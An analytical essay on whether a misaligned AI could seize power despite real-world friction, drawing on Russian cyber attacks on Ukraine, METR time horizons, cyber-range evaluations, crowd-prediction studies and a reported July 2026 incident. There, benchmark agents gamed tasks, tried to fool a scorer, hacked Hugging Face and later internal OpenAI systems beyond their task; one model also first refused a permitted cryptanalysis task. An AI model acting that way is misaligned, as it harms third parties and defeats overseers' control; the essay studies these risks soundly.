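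Patience and many parallel attempts, the pessimists' usual answers to friction, help much more with stealing passwords than with getting a factory permit. Waiting is also risky for an AI whose developers may soon replace it, as Bengio and colleagues noted.

Some objections also depend more than others on what AI could do when they were made. The claims that an AI has no friends, or that robots are too clumsy to repair a power line, could stop being true within a few years. The need for permits, the chance that a worker talks and the time it takes to pour concrete depend much less on how clever the AI is. There may be ways around even these obstacles. Lee accepted in Asterisk that an AI could in principle run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces well before robots could replace them, though he hoped that nobody would put up with it.

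Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed current version of the sceptical view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Kapoor argues that current systems are not on track for general intelligence, and that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power in the world. Recent progress could overturn the first claim, but the second could still hold if AI became much more capable.

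AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this. It predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do stop mattering. That may be right, but the same reply could be made to any proposed obstacle, so it doesn't help determine which obstacles are real. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, make testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* answers that these predictions are already failing or soon will.

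### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can bear on:

- When a hacking attempt, a fraud or an approach to a possible recruit fails, how often does the target notice, and does that lead anyone to the rest of the plan? The value of retries depends on this.
- Do attacks that work in rehearsal have the intended effect on live systems?
- Can AI predict what groups of people will do once they start reacting to it?
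- How far can AI move people's opinions and actions, and does the effect last long enough to be useful?
- Can an AI keep and spend large sums after banks and governments start looking for them?
- Will people do skilled, risky work for an employer they never meet, and how many can take part before one of them talks?
- Which physical tests can better reasoning replace?
- Could an AI become too useful to switch off before anyone had reason to try, and would those who wanted to switch it off be able to act together?
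- How many people would it still need to keep its computers running?

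## What past cyber operations did that their authors did not intend

State hackers have attacked live systems for years, often after long preparation and some rehearsal, so their record is the closest thing to a test of whether digital plans go as intended. Much of that record comes from Ukraine, which Russian groups have attacked repeatedly since 2014. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) examines five of those attacks, using forensic reports, leaked emails and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine. Only one of the five attacks measurably weakened the country, and the attackers lost control of that attack.

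### Speed, intensity and control

A hacker works through a system that somebody else owns. Maschmeyer calls this subversion, and compares the hacker to a spy who takes a job at a factory to sabotage it. Subversion takes few resources because the hacker uses the victim's own equipment to do the damage. But the hacker has to find a flaw that the owners missed, get in unnoticed, learn how the system works and stay hidden until the attack takes effect. If the owners find out before then, they can delete the hacker's program and repair the flaw.

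These demands create his subversive trilemma, in which improving speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two, all else being equal. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity is how many targets it harms and how badly. Control is how far the attacker can steer the system and confine the effects to the intended ones. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Doing more damage means reaching more machines, or better guarded ones, and every extra victim might notice the attack. Sparing bystanders takes longer and usually limits the damage. A spy in difficulty can sometimes force a door, but a hacker can't force a program to do what its code doesn't allow.

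Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its developers gave up speed and spent about five years on it, but it still spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010. It did little harm to the other computers it reached, but the discovery ended the secrecy it depended on. Analysts' estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from a couple of years to almost no time.

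### Five attacks on Ukraine

Maschmeyer attributes four of his five cases to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, and thinks the same agency was probably behind the 2014 attack. He expected Ukraine to be an easy target for such attacks because Russian hackers know the language, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of Ukraine's industry ran on Russian technology.

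| Attack | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours; the vote went ahead |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power, for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes, around midnight |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Roughly 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine; spread to 65 countries |
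| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted, reversibly |

Hackers had to rush their 2014 attack on Ukraine's election commission because the presidential election was called at short notice. Four days before the vote, they disabled the commission's computers, and a front group claimed to have destroyed its network. The hackers had overlooked the backups, which the commission used to restore service before polling day.

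In 2015 they took far more care. After getting into the power companies' office computers, they spent five months reaching the systems that control the equipment and another fourteen learning to operate them. They caused a blackout, but staff at the Soviet-era stations switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. All the affected companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier, but none had reported it or acted on it. Maschmeyer attributes the attackers' partial success to luck. The episode is also some evidence for a low exposure chance, since the attack went ahead even though the victims had found the intruders.

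The 2016 attack could in theory have caused outages lasting days and permanently damaged equipment. The attackers had missed a quirk in how the control systems handled network addresses, so commands meant for the machinery never reached it. The grid operator had also learned from the year before and switched to manual control much faster. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up at some point".

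BadRabbit came after NotPetya and reused most of its code, but this time the group made the damage reversible and kept the program from spreading by itself. The attack had no measurable effect on Ukraine's position. Maschmeyer counts it as well controlled, which is a little odd given that about two-thirds of the victims were in Russia.

Some analysts think Russia meant these attacks only to send a message or test its tools, in which case it would be wrong to call them failures. Maschmeyer replies that the analysts can't agree on what the message was, and that using a tool once lets every future victim repair the flaws it relies on. A more serious worry is that his theory is hard to refute with only five cases. If an attack takes years and still goes wrong, as in 2016, he can say that the attackers were aiming for too much intensity. But the individual mistakes are well documented whether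 or not the theory is right.

### NotPetya

NotPetya is particularly useful evidence because its authors rehearsed. According to Maschmeyer, Sandworm began work in December 2016 and early the next year used two financial institutions to test a way of reaching victims through software updates. In May it got into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program many Ukrainian firms used, and sent out a smaller program that hit 134 victims. One Ukrainian expert thinks this was a trial run to map the network.

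On 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, NotPetya began wiping computers. It displayed a ransom demand, but no key could recover the data. It interrupted banks, power companies, airports and metro services in Ukraine, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's case study for a European database of cyber incidents. It then reached companies that had never used M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting software that first spread it, through their private network links to companies that did. It hit the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's European subsidiary, and a port in Mumbai stopped work. The White House put the damage at more than 10 billion dollars. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw it exploited three months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

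The security firm ESET concluded that the attackers had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. M.E.Doc's makers had sent out a clean update days before the attack, apparently to the attackers' surprise. Only Russian intelligence knows how far it wanted NotPetya to spread. One theory is that it meant to frighten foreign companies out of Ukraine, but it is much harder to believe that it meant to hit Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, or the country's largest bank, Sberbank.

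Maschmeyer credits only one of the five attacks, NotPetya, with shifting the balance of power, because it cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%. But Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union. The United States imposed sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers, and the European Union followed with its own sanctions.

Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance specialist writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, thinks people have drawn too strong a lesson from NotPetya. Published company losses and insurance data account for only about half of the 10 billion dollars in damage attributed to it. He puts the harm to Russian firms at around 245 million dollars. He took the losses of Maersk and Merck as a share of their revenue and applied that share to Rosneft and Sberbank. He kept only a fifth of the result, because the attack hadn't stopped either Russian firm's main business,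 and then scaled up for the smaller victims. He admits the one-fifth is arbitrary, but even three times his total would be less than 0.05% of Russia's economy. He also counts only three state cyber operations since 1998 that caused losses of 800 million dollars or more. If he is right, spillover on this scale is rare, and the best-known case did little harm to the economy of the country behind it.

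That is reassuring for a government considering an attack. It is less relevant to a misaligned AI, for which the main problem with spillover would be the attention it drew. Stuxnet's escape did bystanders very little harm but still exposed the operation. Russia could withstand being blamed for NotPetya, but an AI hiding on other people's servers could not withstand being identified, and a program that spread further than expected could start a search for whoever wrote it.

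### The exceptions since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought many cyber attacks, but few of them mattered. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, counts more than 20 data-wiping programs, none of which spread beyond its intended targets as NotPetya had. He thinks the attackers deliberately held back, which also limited the damage. But he acknowledges that four operations appear to be exceptions to his theory.

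AcidRain, the best known of them, disabled modems on a satellite network run by Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army, as the invasion began. Customers had to replace the modems. Early reports described a "massive loss of communications", but Ukraine's security services later said that the troops had switched to other channels and that military operations had not suffered. The attack also cut off thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe who had nothing to do with the war. Because it probably took more than a year to prepare and its effects spread beyond Ukraine, it fits the trilemma better than it first appears to.

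The outage at the internet provider Ukrtelecom in March 2022 is harder to explain away. The attackers needed only about a month and cut off more than 80% of the company's customers for nearly a day, without damaging anyone else. They used the login details of an employee in territory that Russian troops had occupied. An insider probably also enabled the December 2023 attack on the mobile operator Kyivstar, which cut off millions of people. A Ukrainian security service official said Sandworm had got in through someone at the company.

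The remaining exception is another attack on the power grid, in September 2022, which took only two months to prepare. It built on what the group had learned in 2015 and 2016, and it coincided with missile strikes that blacked out much of eastern Ukraine. An official who worked on the investigation told Maschmeyer that nobody could tell whether the hackers had caused any of the outage.

Maschmeyer concludes from the Ukrtelecom and Kyivstar attacks that hackers do best when they combine digital methods with older ones such as bribery, blackmail and capture. This fits poorly with a plan that uses digital means alone, but rather well with Ajeya Cotra's inside route, because an AI agent that works for a company already has an employee's access. Russia needed an occupying army to get that access at Ukrtelecom. If insiders are what makes an attack fast, damaging and controlled all at once, the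 agents in Cotra's scenario would start with the advantage that Sandworm usually lacked.

### Healey's reply

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, accepts Maschmeyer's trade-offs but not the conclusion that hacking has little strategic use. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he points out that the trade-offs apply just as well to bombing raids and ordinary bank theft, so they can't by themselves show that hacking is a weak instrument. He adds secrecy as a fourth thing attackers trade away. For example, Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 email servers gained speed and reach by hardly bothering to hide.

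Healey's main objection to Maschmeyer concerns attacks that reach many targets from one source. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence compromised one company's software and gained access to 18,000 organisations, of which it exploited more than a hundred. Healey notes that the most successful attacks Maschmeyer discusses, NotPetya and the one on Viasat, were also of this kind. He thinks that studying attacks one at a time misses what many of them achieve together, and that governments may have been holding back so far.

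SolarWinds was espionage, which Maschmeyer's study deliberately leaves out to concentrate on attacks that disrupt or damage something. An AI trying to gain power would often want things that require no disruption, such as access to a company's messages or the use of its computers, and to get them it would not need to know how a power station behaves when someone switches it off. It might need a lot of this access before it had any use for sabotage. The Ukrainian record is therefore better evidence about sabotage than about stealing access.

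### Scarce labour and hidden facts

Some of the failures seem to have come from a shortage of skilled people. Learning a control system took fourteen months mainly because the team was small, and Maschmeyer says that his trade-off holds only at a given level of skill. Thousands of copies of a capable AI could study many targets at once, and AI agents already do much of this kind of work in tests. The copies would still have to trade speed against control, but they might do better on both than Sandworm did. The quirk that spoiled the 2016 attack probably also went unnoticed for lack of people, since a larger team could have tested its program on the same model of equipment.

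More labour would help less with facts that aren't in any copy of the software. The election commission had backups, the power companies had staff who could work the switches by hand, and the Ukrainian army had other ways to communicate. An intruder who could read enough internal documents might have learned all of this. But probably nobody had a complete map of the private links that carried NotPetya out of Ukraine. An attacker could try to map them by probing each network in turn, but that takes time and gives more people a chance to notice. Some facts don't exist yet when the attacker is planning, such as the decision to send out another M.E.Doc update that week.

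The chance of exposure also seems to change during an attack. While intruders are getting in and looking around, failures do them little harm, and even discovery may not stop them. Once the power goes out, everyone knows about the attack, and the engineers who face the next attempt have seen one before. Sandworm could keep coming back because the state behind it survives exposure. A hidden AI might be able to use its access openly only once, however many times it had practised breaking in.

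Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers map networks and keep control of attacks that spread, but also to help defenders find intruders. Healey doubted that defenders would benefit as much as attackers, because new technology has tended to favour attackers and only a wealthy "security one percent" could afford AI defences. What happened in the autumn of 2026 partly contradicts him. AI agents helped OpenAI and its partners find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and everyone who used it could install the fixes. Associated Press' *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night to install them. The FBI advised operators who couldn't update at once to take their sites offline.

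An attacker who had rehearsed against the old version would have found the target changed overnight. But some of the flaws were more than ten years old.

### The outages of November 2026

The repairs also caused trouble. On 17 November the internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communications began to fail, and the agency told most of its staff to stay away or come in late. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP repairs, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, quotes a source who confirmed that PHP maintenance was the cause, though it was not known whether AI had found the flaw. Another person told Matishak that the network had been unstable for weeks.

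It was one of several large failures within a week, and the only one that officials tied to the PHP repairs. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the others. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November because of what the company called a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Microsoft said AI had not caused the failure. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and an internal update at Apple took down its App Store.

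On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of September 2001. Its head, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that the trouble began with a badly installed router on a faulty fibre-optic line in Arkansas. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports his surprise that one device at a remote site could set off enough messages to overwhelm the agency's network. Networks depend on physical equipment, so even a purely digital operation can fail because of a bad cable.

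These organisations owned their systems, had the documentation, could call the people who had built them, and were trying to keep everything running. An intruder would usually know less and have to work in secret, so it should expect surprises of this kind more often, unless it could test more thoroughly than a hurried administrator does. An AI might well test a single program that thoroughly, but it would be much harder to do so for a national network that has grown over decades and that nobody can copy.

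Frequent accidents could also help an intruder hide. Zack Whittaker, a journalist who has covered security for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026) that when people ask him whether a big outage was an attack, the answer is almost always no. He blames old systems and years of underinvestment. An engineer who assumes an outage was an accident will usually be right, which supports Cotra's point that investigators might mistake a hidden AI's failures for ordinary errors. But the AI could not rely on this for long if the failures came close together. After the November outages, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer called for a team of intelligence professionals to test the official explanation, although the government had found no sign of an attack.

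## How AI agents perform in software, in tests and outside them

An AI agent can rehearse on copies of its target's software far more often than Sandworm's small team could, and the copies don't wear out. Often the agent can also use a program to check whether an attempt worked, for example by testing whether a login succeeded.

Automatic checking also helps developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. AI is therefore likely to be best at work that is easiest to retry.

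### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR measures this ability with time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

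Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them much sooner than a person would.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is probably more reliable than the exact lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less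 than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The people METR pays know no more about a project than a new hire would, so a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for three days. But an intruder on an unfamiliar network is also a newcomer, so METR's comparison may be fairer for break-ins than for office work.

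The six runs per task also show how much retries help. METR's example is GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single attempt therefore worked about half the time, and unlimited retries would have raised the success rate only to about two-thirds. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of six would have succeeded 98% of the time. Newer models fail on longer tasks, but I would expect them also to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others.

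The discovery of a flaw in HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, shows what an AI can do when a problem can be solved entirely on a computer. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says HAWK's designers included researchers at the university and at the Dutch research centre CWI. They meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. One researcher, who did not specialise in this branch of cryptography, gave it occasional guidance.

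The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet. The search required no contact with any victim, so its chance of exposure was zero. Having several agents also helped, because one dismissed the key idea as infeasible and another found a way to make it work.

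Anthropic could check the HAWK result easily, because the attack runs from start to finish on a computer. A second result, a faster attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, was harder to check. Mythos Preview at first refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After further prompting, it found the improvement in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was right, so even in mathematics, trials can be slow when their results are hard to check.

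### Work that nobody can mark automatically

Agents do worse in ordinary jobs, where instructions are vague and success is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives figures on how the company's staff use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

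The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extended METR's scale to the strongest models of September 2026 and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times his central figure for real work at OpenAI, about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may arise because employees give the models tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam also considers. Still, a plan of twenty 12-minute steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has about a 1% chance of running without a failure. An agent attempting it would have to notice and fix its own mistakes, which is harder when no program checks the work.

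Other tests of real work had similar results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, and none met its standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year, so this weakness may not last.

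An attacker can also accept worse code than an employer such as OpenAI, whose engineers have to maintain what an agent writes, because the attacker's program needs to work only once. The weakness matters more for the parts of a plan that resemble management, such as deciding whether an administrator has become suspicious or whether to abandon a target.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built to test attack or defence. Researchers can use one to watch an agent carry out a whole intrusion instead of one isolated exercise. The British government's AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking complete control of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it,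 in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Its results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing.

The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. This is weak evidence that industrial systems are safe, because the model got stuck in the part that covers ordinary office computing.

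Both ranges are easier than a real network in ways that affect the argument about retries. They have no active defenders and lack much of the usual security software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. In the earlier arithmetic, this means d is zero. If, for illustration, a defender had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, and catching it ended the attempt, the 30% success rate would drop to about 6%. An attacker that didn't care which company it got into could make up for that by trying many companies, but most of its attempts would end in discovery.

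The simpler hacking tests are becoming too easy for AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026) revisited a set of exercises that most people in an earlier study had failed, even with eight hours and help from a 2025 chatbot. Agents running on publicly available models from early 2026 solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. More recently, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench.

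Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful tests will probably need defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. The researchers also point out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. The AI Security Institute had reached a similar view in April, when it said its future ranges would include monitoring and real-time incident response.

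### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company with real defenders without being asked to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the episode. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they trace it to a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, on which OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. Most of the agents that later became involved were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another, and it didn't know that many of the tasks couldn't be solved in the required way.

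On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and it asked for help there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

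The agents organised this work to a surprising degree. One agent with a large computing budget took over the first agent's notes and assigned jobs to hundreds of others, which often passed on parts of those jobs. Agents agreed on ways to claim a job or veto a risky step, though they sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Others looked for agents that had little budget left and recruited them to take such risks.

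The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the internet. Early the next day it gained access to data on the company's servers, and by that afternoon another agent could run programs there. About 700 agents, over 90% of those then active on the message board, joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task and unethical. They reached private databases and code but found little that helped them with the scorer.

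The attack began to weaken before Hugging Face stopped it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, but don't know which. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest. One of them mistook the refusals for a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

### What failure cost the agents

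Agents in runs before 8 July had already been leaving one another messages, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded the software store and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, and replaced the store with a fresh one, which erased the messages. It let the tests resume on 7 July. About a day later, new agents with no access to the old messages had set up two message boards independently of each other. Pessimists may find this the most worrying part, because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, so removing one group's work may not stop the next group from repeating it.

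The agents also got into a live company's systems without a copy to practice on. Hundreds of them used sustained trial and error and pooled what they learned, and many of their failures led to better attempts. That is close to what Karnofsky imagined for a much larger population of human-level AIs, and it helps explain why Cotra took the incident so seriously.

But failure had few consequences for the agents, because OpenAI was paying for their computing and those with impossible tasks had almost nothing to lose by cheating. They also made little effort to hide from people. An AI that had to stay hidden could hardly send 700 agents against one company over a weekend. If it made fewer, quieter attempts, it would lose much of what made this attack effective.

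The imaginary scorer is also evidence against the idea that many agents will correct one another's errors. It was fog in Clausewitz's sense, and sharing information spread the error. New agents learned about the supposed check from the board, so adding agents led to more work on the wrong problem.

The investigators warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they relied on heavily to read about 1,300 very long records, made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive the agents' coordination was. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted.

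On 19 July, after Hugging Face's lockout, five agents inside OpenAI built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). Some agents thus got much closer to their goal after the outside attack had failed, which fits Cotra's view that the inside of an AI company is the more valuable place to be.

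People responded to the attack, whereas the simple arithmetic of retries assumes that they won't. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has its strongest models probe the containment for weaknesses, and has a central system for halting jobs. It also used the incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so in 48% of cases, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but the test covers a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew to look for.

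## Why trials on live markets, societies and politics cannot simply be repeated

An agent that tried the July attack again after OpenAI had tightened its systems would have faced different conditions. This is a bigger problem in markets and electorates than in software, because they are made up of people who notice what someone is doing and adjust to it.

### Policies that change the people they act on

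Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. Their data showed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a relationship called the Phillips curve. The large statistical models of the time implied that a government could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these models could not support such a conclusion, however well they fitted past data.

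In his example, sellers see the price of their own product immediately but have to guess what is happening to prices in general. When their price goes up, they can't tell whether people want more of the product or money is losing value. They assume it is a bit of both and produce somewhat more:

output above normal = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%. A year of 4% inflation will then raise output, and an economist who studies enough such years will find a consistent relationship between inflation and output. But if the government holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, and the extra output disappears because inflation no longer exceeds what they expect. The strength of output's response to unexpected inflation can also change. When general prices become more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation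 and increase output less.

The Lucas critique is the general form of this argument. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect, so a model fitted under the old policy may fail under the new one. Lucas still thought that short-term forecasts often work, because people usually adjust slowly, and that economists could forecast the response to a stable rule that everyone understood. He doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the response to arbitrary, unannounced policies. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

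A hidden AI can't do that. It would benefit from the slow adjustment, since people who haven't noticed anything keep behaving as before. But its forecasts would become less reliable once its actions were large enough to notice, which is probably when it would need them most.

### When refitting a forecast settles down

One remedy is to keep updating the model as people react. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can refit its model to the new data, but using the new model changes the data again.

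Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear when the bank uses those settings. Each refit chooses

θ(next) = the settings with the smallest average loss on D(θ(now))

where the loss measures how bad the model's errors are. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, which limits how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means the data firmly determine the best model. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. In words, people must react weakly to a new model compared with how firmly the data determine the best one. Each refit multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten refits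 shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

If people react more strongly, refitting may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The refitted model then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast would alternate in a similar way if every driver took whichever road was forecast to be clear.

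Perdomo and colleagues' result favours an AI whose targets react only mildly, as many customers do. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, so it doesn't cover opponents who remember the last attempt and prepare for the next. Refitting the model also requires using it on real people and waiting to see what they do. Somebody planning a coup can't do that every month, as a bank can.

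### Eight histories of the same songs

People can be hard to forecast even when nobody is trying to defeat the forecaster. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment, usually called Music Lab, that let the same market develop several times. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

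Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second showed them in a list with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

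Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity was also more unequal in the worlds with download counts, and both the inequality and the unpredictability grew when the list put popular songs first.

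Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, because the groups were alike and the songs identical. The results differed because of who happened to arrive early and what they chose. This is a reason to doubt that a clever enough AI could predict a society from data about its members. It also makes learning from history risky. Within any one world people seem to agree about what is good, so the winner looks predictable afterwards, and a forecaster who has seen only that world may mistake a chance result for a general rule.

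Downloading a free song is not much like joining a revolt, and the experiment concerns only forecasts made before anything has happened. An AI that watched the early downloads could update its forecast or try to influence the result by faking the counts. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up study, found that false information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, but also led people to download fewer songs overall. Manipulating a crowd may therefore reduce its interest.

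### Markets that respond

Finance provides a better measure of how fast people react, because their reactions show up in prices. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), collected 97 patterns that academic studies had found in share prices, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the shares expected to do well and betting against those expected to do badly. They compared these returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication.

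McLean and Pontiff examined patterns that published studies had found to predict stock returns. In the period each study covered, the average pattern earned about 0.58% a month. The return was 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the first decline probably reflects luck, since researchers who search through enough data will find patterns that arose by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop, about 32% of the original return, to investors who read the research and traded on it. The decline was smaller where the shares were expensive or risky to trade.

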